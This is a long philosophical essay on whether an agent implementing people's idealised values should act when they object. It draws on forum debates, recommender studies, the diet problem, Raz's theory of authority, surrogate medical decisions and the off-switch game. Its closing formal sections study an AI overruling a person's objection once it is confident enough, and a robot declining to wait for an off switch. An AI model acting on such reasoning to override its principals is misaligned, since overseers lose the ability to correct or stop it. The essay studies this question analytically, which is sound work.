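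A person may also reject what their values recommend because they are attached to a means. Ruth kept the bakery going to hold her family together, but her children have left and the bakery now keeps her from seeing them. If that was its only purpose, she is mistaken about what serves her values. But people often start to value something for its results and later value it for its own sake. If Ruth has done so, the bakery is now one of her ends and the agent has left it out. The horrified people in TheOtherDave's test, who miss something they hold sacred, could be in either position.

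Ruth may also be in conflict with herself. In a separate discussion, TheOtherDave described himself as a shifting coalition of parts, each with its own values. What "Dave" endorses depends on which alliance is in charge. An alliance usually keeps the commitments that earlier ones made, because breaking them would make its own less credible. But it also often fails to follow through, and Dave says that he forgot, got distracted or was weak-willed. This works well enough in everyday life, but he doubted that it would survive high stakes. If the United States agreed to join a world government, Montana might secede, and the federal government could keep issuing the same statements even though it no longer spoke for Montana. Similarly, the prospect of having his values implemented across the world might break up the coalition that currently speaks for Dave.

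On this picture, each part has a reason to want most of the others excluded from the extraction. Suppose love of traditional crafts makes up 10% of Ruth's values but 30% of humanity's. Judged by that value alone, the agent would do better to extrapolate humanity's values than Ruth's. TheOtherDave thought that if a part of a person had no internal conflict, it would be too simple for the other parts to trust with so much power. If so, an extraction must either start from something too simple to be a human being or include values that clash.

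Another commenter replied that he had already decided, at least implicitly, which parts of himself to include. TheOtherDave doubted that he had ever made that decision consistently, but he accepted that it was a matter of degree and that whichever coalition was speaking would endorse some things fairly steadily. This steadiness limits what the picture can explain. The agent has good reason to ask Ruth again if she has refused once, tired, at the end of a shift, but it can hardly dismiss her answer as the view of a passing coalition if she has refused for years and in every mood. Her approval, even if cheerful, might also come from only part of her.

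Fear of change could produce the same answer. We can check this by imagining that Ruth already lives near her daughter and asking whether she would leave to run a bakery. If she would refuse that too, she is probably resisting change itself. The check isn't conclusive, because someone who has built a life in a place has reasons to stay that a newcomer wouldn't have.

Finally, the agent may have made an error. Suppose it noticed that Ruth phones her daughter every evening and inferred that she longs to be near her, when she phones out of duty. A third participant in the exchange with eli_sennesh observed that specifying the extraction procedure formally doesn't prevent such errors, because the specification may contain a false assumption or a step that only appears justified. eli_sennesh recommended checking the program and its inputs, then repeating the extraction, perhaps with separate samples.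 Repetition is a good way to catch random errors, but it won't catch an agent that mistakes duty for longing every time.

Ruth's "no" is compatible with all five explanations. The more often people refuse plans that are right for them, the less strongly a refusal suggests that the agent made an error. Suppose an agent misreads people's values in 10 cases out of 100, and people reject 9 of the 10 resulting plans. If they also reject 20% of the 90 correct plans, that adds 18 refusals, so 9 of the 27 refusals, or about 33%, result from an error. If they reject 60%, that adds 54 refusals, and the share falls to 9 of 63, or about 14%.

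These figures are also invented, but they show an awkward consequence of TheOtherDave's trade-off. If people reject more correct plans as idealisation goes deeper, a refusal becomes weaker evidence that the agent has made a mistake, even though deeper idealisation has more steps that could go wrong. The agent can learn more by telling Ruth about the buyer's promise, asking her on another day, or asking for her reasons. TheOtherDave concluded that people should trust a more reliable tool over their own brains, but Ruth's refusal is weak evidence of whether she has such a tool.

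### Measured gaps between choices and ideals

Nobody can compare Ruth's present opinions with those she would hold after two hundred years of reflection, but researchers have measured the much smaller gap between what people choose online and what they say they would like to choose.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and were then recommended one of ten articles they hadn't seen. Depending on the group, this was the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted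 they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random. All participants then had to read the recommended article, even if they would have preferred a random one.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Apart from the share who chose the article, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Recommendation fitted to actual preferences | Recommendation fitted to ideal preferences |
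|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The models fitted to ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while those fitted to actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants enjoyed the tempting articles more but thought their time was better spent on the others. This is a small example of the difference between liking something and endorsing it. It also suggests that approval can rise when an agent first moves from what people choose towards what they wish they chose, whereas approval falls steadily in the table of invented numbers.

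Even participants who had declined the recommended article reported this benefit. The ideal recommendations' advantage on feeling better off and on time well spent did not depend significantly on whether people had chosen to read the article, so a refusal beforehand was a poor guide to how they would judge the experience afterwards. But this is weak evidence about Ruth. The article took about two minutes to read, and the researchers had picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. The "ideal" was what participants said they would ideally want, and none of them had to accept a verdict they found incomprehensible.

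An audit of a real platform found a smaller and less uniform gap. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets each user was shown by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by the user's likelihood of engaging with them, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24.

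On this evidence, engagement is a tolerable guide to what people say they want to see in general, but a poor one for political content. Following stated preferences also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, mainly because fewer tweets came from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People might approve of such a feed today but want a different one after hearing more of the other side's arguments. The researchers couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, because they had so few tweets to choose from and half had been picked for engagement.

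A follow-up, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with the broader values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. The researchers measured each user's own values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then correlated the two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

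The type of engagement may explain part of the mismatch. Among Democrats, reposting correlated with their own values at 0.41, liking at 0.25 and replying at −0.07. The correlations for Republicans followed the same order, at 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People may often reply to posts because they object to them, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people do reply for this reason, the feed treats angry replies as requests for more, an extraction error of the kind that could have misled Ruth's agent. A user who rejects the feed would then have a more accurate view of their own values than the system inferred. This explanation still needs a causal test, and the data on personal engagement come from only 149 participants.

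*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, so a good recommender could hardly avoid asking its users. That is probably too strong if it means that behaviour contains no information about these preferences, since reposting tracks people's values fairly well. Khambatta and colleagues also predicted the ideal preferences of people they had never asked about their ideals, but they could do so only because they had asked 898 others.

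Asking people what they want has limits too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited a news recommender with 698 users and found that the category people clicked most was among their stated preferences in 77% of cases. But the overlap between all the categories they had listed and all those they clicked averaged only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical lists. This doesn't necessarily show a conflict between choices and values, since someone who lists politics and sport as interests may also like reading recipes.

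People may also want their ideals in moderation. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to design a feed for an imagined user, they prioritized accuracy and diversity but balanced them against content the user would find engaging and relevant. An agent that supplied only high-quality articles would have misread them, just as eli_sennesh's AI would misread people if it turned everybody into a moral exemplar. Because the researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between their stated and revealed preferences, we can't infer from the study how common such gaps are.

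Some newer systems ask users what they want and build a feed from the answers. In the field study reported in *Compass* (2026), people whose feeds followed their own reflections saw significantly more of the videos they had asked for than users of a baseline system, and spent a larger share of their viewing time on them. This suggests that people's choices differ from their ideals partly because feeds don't show them enough of what they would ideally watch.

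*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles a small version of TheOtherDave's test. Researchers interviewed people about what they wanted, built feeds from the interviews, and showed them the results beside a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference in 23% of cases. The difference was statistically significant, so the interviews captured something people cared about. But the ratings don't show why some participants preferred the baseline. Some may have described their wishes badly, some may have found that they disliked what they had asked for, and the system may have built some feeds that didn't match the interviews.

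## The nutrition analogy and the argument from reliability

TheOtherDave's advice to trust a more reliable tool over one's own brain rests on an argument he made in another LessWrong discussion. A commenter there distrusted CEV and preferred an AI that relied on what people want now, and TheOtherDave replied with a story about food to test that preference.

Suppose you are leaving Earth on a spaceship for thirty years, and there are only two ways to choose the food. You can choose it yourself, right now, without any research, or an expert can choose it from an analysis of your body's nutritional needs, without any input from you. What outcome would you expect from each method? Now suppose that a hundred arbitrarily selected people are leaving on similar ships, and that your choice of method applies to them too. What would you expect then?

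Asking the question about a hundred strangers makes it harder to answer out of vanity, because someone who believes they know unusually well which foods suit them can hardly believe the same of everyone.

The commenter chose the expert, on the assumption that this expert understood nutrition far better than today's specialists, whose knowledge the commenter called unreliable and contradictory. TheOtherDave answered that perfect knowledge would be wonderful but was not his point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

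1. A person has two processes available for making a decision, P1 and P2, and wants the decision to serve their values.
2. If P1 is more reliable than P2, P1 will get the person better results.
3. This holds even if P1 is imperfect, and even if P2 consists of asking one's own brain and doing what it says.
4. The person should therefore ask which process is more reliable. They should not ask which is perfect, or which one is located in their brain.

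This reliability argument says nothing yet about machines. To apply it to them we need a further premise:

5. Some external system could serve a person's values more reliably than the person's own judgement does.

If all five are true, the person should let the system decide, even when they dislike what it decides.

In step 2, "better results" has to mean better on average, because a good process can have bad luck. "Reliable" also has to take account of how bad the mistakes are. Suppose an expert stocks 95 of 100 ships perfectly but forgets vitamin C on the other five, while travellers left to themselves stock 60 well and pack too many biscuits on the other 40. The expert is right more often, but five crews get scurvy. If we measure reliability by the average value of the results, step 2 is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is then about step 5 and whether P1 and P2 are the only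 options.

The argument still relies partly on approval, because the commenter approved of letting the expert choose, but the commenter approved of that process without having seen its result. A traveller who made the same choice might open the first crate and find thirty years' supply of liver. If the expert really was more reliable, she was right to hand over the decision, but the expert may still have chosen badly for her.

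### Bodies and values

The commenter's main objection was that nutrition is unlike most of what people care about. Which diet is healthy is an objective and fairly narrow question. People who fully understood the human body would disagree little about it, and most travellers wouldn't suffer much from healthy food that didn't quite match their tastes. CEV also has to address many questions that are mostly or entirely subjective.

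This concedes more to the story than it needs to. The expert answers a narrow question about the traveller's body, but stocking the ship also determines much of how she will live for thirty years, or about 33,000 meals. A blood analysis won't show that she keeps kosher, or that Sunday lunch is the best part of her week. TheOtherDave asked what outcome to expect, which suggests an answer in terms of health, and the commenter predicted fewer nutritional problems. Someone who predicted how many travellers would look forward to dinner might have chosen differently.

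People who feed real astronauts have requirements besides health. NASA's *Food and Nutrition* (2023) lists "Food Acceptability" and "Food Quality" as separate requirements in its technical standards. Even if taste has no value in itself, acceptability matters for a practical reason, since the crew won't get nutrients from food they don't eat.

Ceglowski's *Mars For The Rest of Us* describes how NASA added large amounts of potassium to the food on a moon mission because the astronaut James Irwin had developed heart symptoms on the previous flight. NASA also pressed the crew to drink an orange drink laced with potassium. An open microphone then picked up John Young complaining to Charlie Duke about his stomach and the resulting gas. Young said he had not eaten so much citrus in twenty years, and that after another twelve days he would never eat any again.

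Young presumably cared more about his heart than about twelve days of indigestion, so the diet may have served his values even though he complained about it. But Ceglowski says NASA had overcompensated. If so, a real mistake caused his indigestion, and his complaint was useful evidence of it even though he couldn't have known the right dose. An expert who took no input from him would have ignored that evidence.

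TheOtherDave's general answer to objections of this kind was that P1 only has to be better than P2. An expert who knows nothing about Sunday lunch may still do better than a traveller who knows nothing about vitamins. This answer works when the person's values settle what would be best. It fails for Nadia, the pianist, because her values don't settle whether she should tour or teach, so there is no answer for one process to find more reliably than another. The commenter's term "subjective" doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Whether the traveller would miss bread is subjective in the sense that it depends on her, but the question has an answer that an expert might discover.

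The commenter then proposed using different processes for different questions. Expert opinion would suit well-understood factual questions that nobody has politicised, and a rule against interference would suit matters where people are likely to meddle in one another's decisions and disagree about whether they may. TheOtherDave accepted that this might be so, but saw no a priori reason to believe that any of these processes was in his brain. He is right that nothing guarantees this, but there are ordinary reasons to expect it for some questions. The traveller has observed her own eating more than anyone else has, and Ruth, the baker who phones her daughter every evening, is better placed than most observers to know whether she calls out of longing or duty.

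They also disagreed about what is wrong with deciding for others. The commenter's objection was that others may force people into wrong decisions, not that people go without the experience of deciding. TheOtherDave replied that leaving people to decide can also lead them into wrong decisions, so if wrong decisions are the problem, the solution is to use whichever process best avoids them. He compared decision-making to infrastructure, saying that few people who use a reliable water supply mind going without the experience of building one.

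TheOtherDave's reply works against the objection as the commenter put it. But the commenter had given up a better objection, which is that some people do mind having decisions made for them. A man who builds his own house may know that a contractor would build a sounder one. If part of what he wants is to have built it himself, the contractor's house serves his values less well. TheOtherDave could accept this and say that a reliable process would notice and let the man build his own house. The argument would then still be valid, but we could no longer use it to determine how many decisions the process should take over.

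### Mistakes that people can take back

In reply to the argument, the commenter preferred an AI that lets people choose wherever they can recover from a mistake, while giving them expert advice. TheOtherDave agreed that people should have the expert's opinion.

Recoverability is a sensible consideration, and it explains why the spaceship story favours the expert so strongly. On Earth, someone who buys the wrong food can go back to the shop. The traveller can't, and she would have to live with one hurried decision for thirty years. If the ship called at a port every month, most people would probably rather stock it themselves, consulting the expert's list. The person and the two processes would be the same, but mistakes would do much less harm, and she could learn from them each month.

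The rule is harder to apply than it looks. A smoker can recover from almost any single cigarette, but perhaps not from forty years of smoking. People also have to notice a mistake before they can recover from it, and a poor diet can do harm for a long time before the person feels ill. If Ruth sold the bakery, she could later buy another, but she couldn't get back the years in between or the shop her father founded.

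An irrecoverable decision doesn't automatically belong to the expert either, because the expert's mistakes are then irrecoverable too. If the expert misreads the blood test, the traveller is stuck with the resulting diet until she comes home. Choosing the worse process does more harm when the decision is irrecoverable, so it is more important to know which process is better, and people often disagree about that.

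### Handing over the wheel

TheOtherDave gave a second example, the self-driving car. Once such a car is good enough, he wrote, letting human drivers override it is at best unnecessary and at worst "stupidly dangerous". Another LessWrong commenter had developed the comparison with CEV in more detail, arguing that people want a robot to drive as they would if they were calmer and more attentive, thought faster, had sharper eyes and knew the roads better. A robot doesn't drink, tire or lose its temper, and it would stop for a grandmother at a crossing. On this view, the car carries out a limited form of extrapolated volition even in routine driving, such as merging into traffic.

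Driving seems to meet the commenter's condition that the task be narrow and its result measurable. We can compare crashes per mile for robots and for people. But the comparison works partly because the passenger has already chosen the destination. Suppose she asks to go to the pub, but the car takes her to the gym because it has recorded that she wishes she drank less. It may drive there more safely than she could, but its safety record gives her no reason to think it chose the right destination. The kind of implementing agent at issue here would also choose goals as well as the means of reaching them.

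Even the driving involves questions of value. As Roff argued in *The Folly of Trolleys* (2018), scholars and pundits have focused on whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody, and have neglected many design choices that matter more morally. She thinks people can see these choices once they understand the mathematics of how the vehicles learn. For example, a designer has to decide how much delay a passenger should accept to give cyclists more room. Counting crashes won't settle that, because crash counts don't measure the value of a passenger's time.

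The argument against the override also overlooks that a person who is less reliable than the agent overall may still improve its results by stepping in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car crashes on 10 trips in 10,000 and its passenger, driving alone, would crash on 100. She is then allowed to brake when something alarms her. If this prevents four of the car's crashes and causes one new one, the total falls to seven, which is fewer than either would have alone. If she brakes out of nerves and causes twenty, the total rises well above ten. Whether to keep the brake depends on how well she judges when to use it, which the crash rates for driving alone don't measure. A passenger who drives much worse than the car might still be good at noticing that mud has covered its camera.

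In the spaceship story, the expert may not take input and the traveller may not do research. These stipulations rule out a third process, in which the expert proposes a list and the traveller crosses out the liver.

### A computer plans dinner

One real attempt to let an expert process choose somebody's food allowed such a third process. During the Second World War the US Army wanted a cheap diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs, and Jerry Cornfield worked on the problem. The economist George Stigler worked on it separately and published his version in 1945. The mathematician George Dantzig, who later devised a general method for solving such problems, told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990).

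Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to x₇₇ be the amounts of 77 foods, c₁ to c₇₇ their prices, aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i in a unit of food j, and bᵢ the minimum amount of nutrient i that a person needs. The task is then to

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each of nine nutrients, with no xⱼ below zero.

This is a linear programme, which means that the cost and every condition are simple weighted sums. Stigler's minimums included 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 75 milligrams of vitamin C a day. He knew of no exact method, so he used an ingenious shortcut and arrived at this annual diet, at 1939 prices:

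| Food | Amount for a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |
| Total | | $39.93 |

In 1947 nine clerks with hand-operated calculators applied Dantzig's new simplex method to Stigler's data. After about 120 person-days of work, they found the true minimum, $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

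This diet is a superb answer to the problem stated, but it means eating about 350 grams of dried beans a day for life. It is monotonous because, when a programme of this form has a cheapest solution, it always has one that uses no more foods than there are nutrient conditions, here nine, and the formula doesn't reward adding a tenth. The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an introduction to the mathematics, warns that the optimal menu may not be palatable. Garille (2001) quotes the food writer Jeffrey Steingarten, who had read that the cheapest survival diet consists of peanut butter, whole wheat bread, dried milk and a vitamin pill, and wondered whether it could be made palatable.

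A government nutritionist was unfriendly to Dantzig when he asked for data. He attributed this to a footnote in which Stigler mocked tax-supported officials for recommending low-cost diets that cost twice as much as his. Their diets may have cost more because the officials expected people to eat the food.

Minimising cost is the right objective for some purposes. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts how Mollie Orshansky derived a US poverty line in the 1960s by multiplying the cost of a cheap but adequate diet by three, because the average family spent a third of its income on food. Such a calculation can help measure whether a family can afford to eat without being used to choose the family's meals.

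In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. A colleague, Ray Fulkerson, thought this was crazy, because people solved such models to produce schedules for others to follow, not for themselves. Dantzig went ahead with a model that included more than 500 foods, limited him to 1,500 calories a day and dropped cost. Since the trouble with diets was hunger, he programmed the computer to maximise the feeling of being full, which he measured by each food's weight minus its water. His wife Anne agreed to cook whatever came out.

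| Menu | Its most striking item | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 gallons of vinegar | Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food |
| Second | 200 bouillon cubes a day | He tried four in a cup, spat them out, and set a limit of three a day |
| Third | Two pounds of bran a day | Anne predicted that he would not make it to the hospital, and he limited the bran |
| Fourth | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Anne took over |

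Anne had been studying the menus and thought they contained some good ideas. She put him on a diet of her own and he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar error came from the data. The source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so the computer counted every gallon as filling. The bouillon menu was possible because the model had no limit on salt. When Dantzig asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't include one, the doctor said that none was necessary, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The people who wrote the requirements had relied on eaters' good sense, which Dantzig's model left out. When he later limited bran, the computer selected a food with similar nutrients and the same drawback.

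So the eater was right each time. The Dantzigs didn't reject the menus for being unfamiliar, either. Anne called the rest of the first one a bit weird but conceivable and was apparently prepared to cook it. But she couldn't have solved a linear programme with 500 variables in her head, and she drew on the computer's suggestions to make her own diet, which worked on the one measure that Dantzig reports.

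A more recent case is less clear. Jeremy Kun, a programmer, wrote a similar programme for his father, who wanted to eat as few calories as possible while getting all the recommended nutrients. An early version required water and proposed two litres of red wine a day, because Kun hadn't set a limit on alcohol. He then capped every food at a kilogram. A sample run with that cap included exactly one kilogram of raw alfalfa sprouts, along with mackerel, sweet potato, a glass or two of muscat and 87.5 grams of fresh rosemary. His father tried putting all the ingredients of such diets into an omelette or a smoothie, but the results were so unpalatable that he seems to have given up.

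The programme did what Kun's father had asked, and he still didn't want the result. Kun's explanation is that his father discovered he didn't want to be at the extreme end of the trade-off between taste and health. If so, the stated objective was only part of what he valued, and the programme failed by following it literally. But he might have meant exactly what he said and lacked the resolve to drink the smoothie, like the smoker who wishes she had never started. We can't tell which from his refusal, but it would help to know whether he was relieved to stop or disappointed in himself.

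Kun suggests learning from recipes which foods go well together and letting the eater adjust the balance between taste and health. Institutions have tried something similar. Locks (1980) describes menu planning for dormitories and cafeterias, in which a dietitian lists dishes for each meal and each diner chooses a limited number of them. The dietitian can make sure that no combination is dangerous without knowing what each diner likes.

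### An authority one should obey

The computer would have been no use to the Dantzigs if Anne had corrected every menu until it matched the supper she would have cooked anyway. The philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this difficulty in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he asks when one person has legitimate authority over another. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to establish such authority is to show that the second person will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Someone with a bad heart, for example, has reasons to take the right dose of a drug. If she gets closer to that dose by following her doctor than by calculating it herself, the thesis supports following the doctor.

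This closely resembles steps 2 to 4 of the reliability argument, and Raz draws a similar conclusion about disagreement. For him, a legitimate directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it was based on. If the patient treats the doctor's figure as just one consideration and changes it whenever her own calculation differs, she loses the benefit of the doctor's better judgment about doses.

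But Raz leaves open that a directive might lose its force when it is clearly mistaken, and he distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. Suppose somebody adds thirty numbers, all but one of them whole, and reports a whole number as the total. The error may be tiny, but anybody can see it at once. A total that is off by thousands may look plausible until someone checks every step. Someone who rejects only clearly mistaken directives doesn't have to redo the expert's work, and so still benefits from the expert's advantage.

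The 500 gallons of vinegar were a clear mistake in this sense. Most of what Ruth might object to in her agent's plan is not a clear mistake, because deciding whether she would be happier near her daughter means weighing much the same considerations as the agent did. But a person who dislikes a recommendation can easily mistake a strong reaction, such as disgust, for a clear error. TheOtherDave expected the idealised world to look alien and somewhat disgusting to present people even if it was the right one.

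Raz later limited the thesis, in "The Problem of Authority" (2006), to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the help of authority. The dose of a heart drug is such a matter. Choosing whom to marry is a common example of an exception, since many people would rightly refuse an excellent match that an expert had imposed on them.

The reliability argument can perhaps accommodate this exception, because a process that served the person's values would identify the choices they needed to make themselves and leave those to them. That answer protects step 2, but it means the process also determines the limit of its own authority. A person who thinks that limit is in the wrong place is in the position Ruth was in at the start, disagreeing with a process whose judgment is supposedly better than theirs.

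Raz's authorities differ from an implementing agent in two more ways. First, Raz is concerned with the reasons that apply to a person, which may differ from what the person would want after idealisation. Second, his authorities tell people what to do. The patient still has to swallow the tablet, so advice she can't bring herself to follow does nothing to improve her compliance with reason. An agent that restocks the ship while the traveller sleeps doesn't need her to follow any advice. It can therefore succeed where an authority would fail, but it can also make a mistake before anyone has had a chance to refuse.

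### Relatives, predictors and patients

Whether an outsider can know what someone wants better than chance, or better than another outsider, is partly an empirical question, and doctors face it daily. When a patient can't speak, they often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them tried to predict their answers. Across 16 studies and 19,526 pairs of answers, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had picked the person who would decide, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

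People who may have known the patient for decades did only moderately better than a coin flip, which would get a yes-or-no question right half the time. Some simple rules might do as well. If 70% of patients would accept a certain treatment, someone who had never met any of them could be right 70% of the time by always predicting yes.

Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues suggested adapting a language model to the individual patient, using material such as emails, social media posts and medical records. They argued that such a system was feasible and desirable, but did not test one. One worry is that few people write emails about treatments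 such as mechanical ventilation, so the model would have to infer a great deal from what they wrote about other things.

Such a predictor could be more accurate than a tired and frightened relative, and if it is, the reliability argument gives a good reason to use it. But these studies measure accuracy as agreement with what patients say they would choose. Suppose a mother doesn't understand what life on a ventilator is like, and her daughter correctly works out what she would want if she did. The studies would count the daughter's answer as wrong if her mother had given a different one.

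People's answers also change over time. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues used 24 studies to calculate how often people kept the same wishes. In 17 of these, more than 70% of preferences were stable, but many still changed. A predictor that perfectly matched what a patient said in January might therefore not match what she says in December.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge the lives they are asked to imagine. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods at random moments during the day. The two groups' moods were about equally good, although the healthy people expected life on dialysis to make them considerably less happy. Someone who says in good health that she would refuse dialysis may be relying partly on this mistake. That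 gives some support to step 5, since an adviser who knew the figures could correct her. It doesn't show that she would accept dialysis once she knew them, because she may have other reasons for refusing, and a person can be in a good mood without endorsing the life she has.

The medical studies can't establish step 5 in any case. If success means matching what the patient says, then asking a patient who can speak gives a perfect score. The studies can therefore show who should stand in for a patient who can't speak, but not whether anyone chooses better than a patient who is awake and objecting. Testing that would require a different standard, such as what people think of a decision after living with it. Khambatta and colleagues could use such a standard because their participants only had to read an article for two minutes, but a patient who refuses treatment and dies can't report afterwards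 that she would rather have had it.

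## When an agent should act despite an objection: formal models

The medical studies had no independent measure of which choice was better for the patient. A formal model doesn't need one, because the modeller decides how much an act is worth to the principal, how confident the agent is that the act is good, and how often the principal misjudges such acts. We can then calculate what an agent that cares only about the principal's values should do when the principal objects. In most of these models, an objection matters only as evidence about the act, just as Fred's dismay at the empty box was evidence that his helper had got something wrong.

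### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model. A robot is considering an act worth U to a person. It aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know U, which may be negative. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

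Suppose she is perfectly rational, in the sense that she allows the act exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then produces U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, it does best by acting when the average value E[U] is positive and switching itself off otherwise, which gives max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

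E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead expects a value between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but booking outright would be better if the interruption to Alice reduced the value of asking by more than 0.5.

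Waiting is valuable because a rational person is more likely to press the switch when the act is bad. Lightning that might disable the robot has no such connection with U, so the robot has good reason to protect itself from lightning. An irrational person is somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For less extreme cases they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and they derive the gain from waiting:

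Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and she is good at telling better acts from worse ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

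### A person who is wrong 30% of the time

The effect of her mistakes is easier to see when the act has only two possible values. Suppose it is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, while doing nothing is worth 0. The person judges wrongly 30% of the time, so she objects to 30% of good acts and 70% of bad ones. The agent initially gives a probability of 60% to the act's being good, and then she objects. By Bayes' rule:

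P(good, given the objection) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The act is now worth 0.39 × 10 − 0.61 × 20 ≈ −8.3, so the agent should stop. If it had started at 95%, the same objection would have had less effect:

P(good, given the objection) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

The act is still worth 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 20 ≈ +6.7, and the agent should go ahead.

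The act is worth doing only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be good. Working backwards from that gives the agent's best policy for every starting point:

| Agent's initial probability that the act is good | If she says nothing | If she approves | If she objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 46% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 46% to 67% | Stop | Act | Stop |
| 67% to 82% | Act | Act | Stop |
| Above 82% | Act | Act | Act |

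Her opinion affects the outcome only in the two middle rows. The agent that started at 60% would have stopped even if she had said nothing, so only her approval would have changed its decision. Above 82%, the agent no longer defers to her, even though it is still unsure whether the act is good.

How confident the agent must be before it overrules her depends on how she errs. The example assumes that she misjudges good and bad acts equally often. If she objected to 60% of good acts and 90% of bad ones, like the people in the earlier example who rejected most of the plans that were right for them, the agent should start overruling her once it is 75% confident, before she objects, that the act is good. If she misjudged only 9% of good acts and 9% of bad ones, even the agent that started out 95% confident should stop when she objects.

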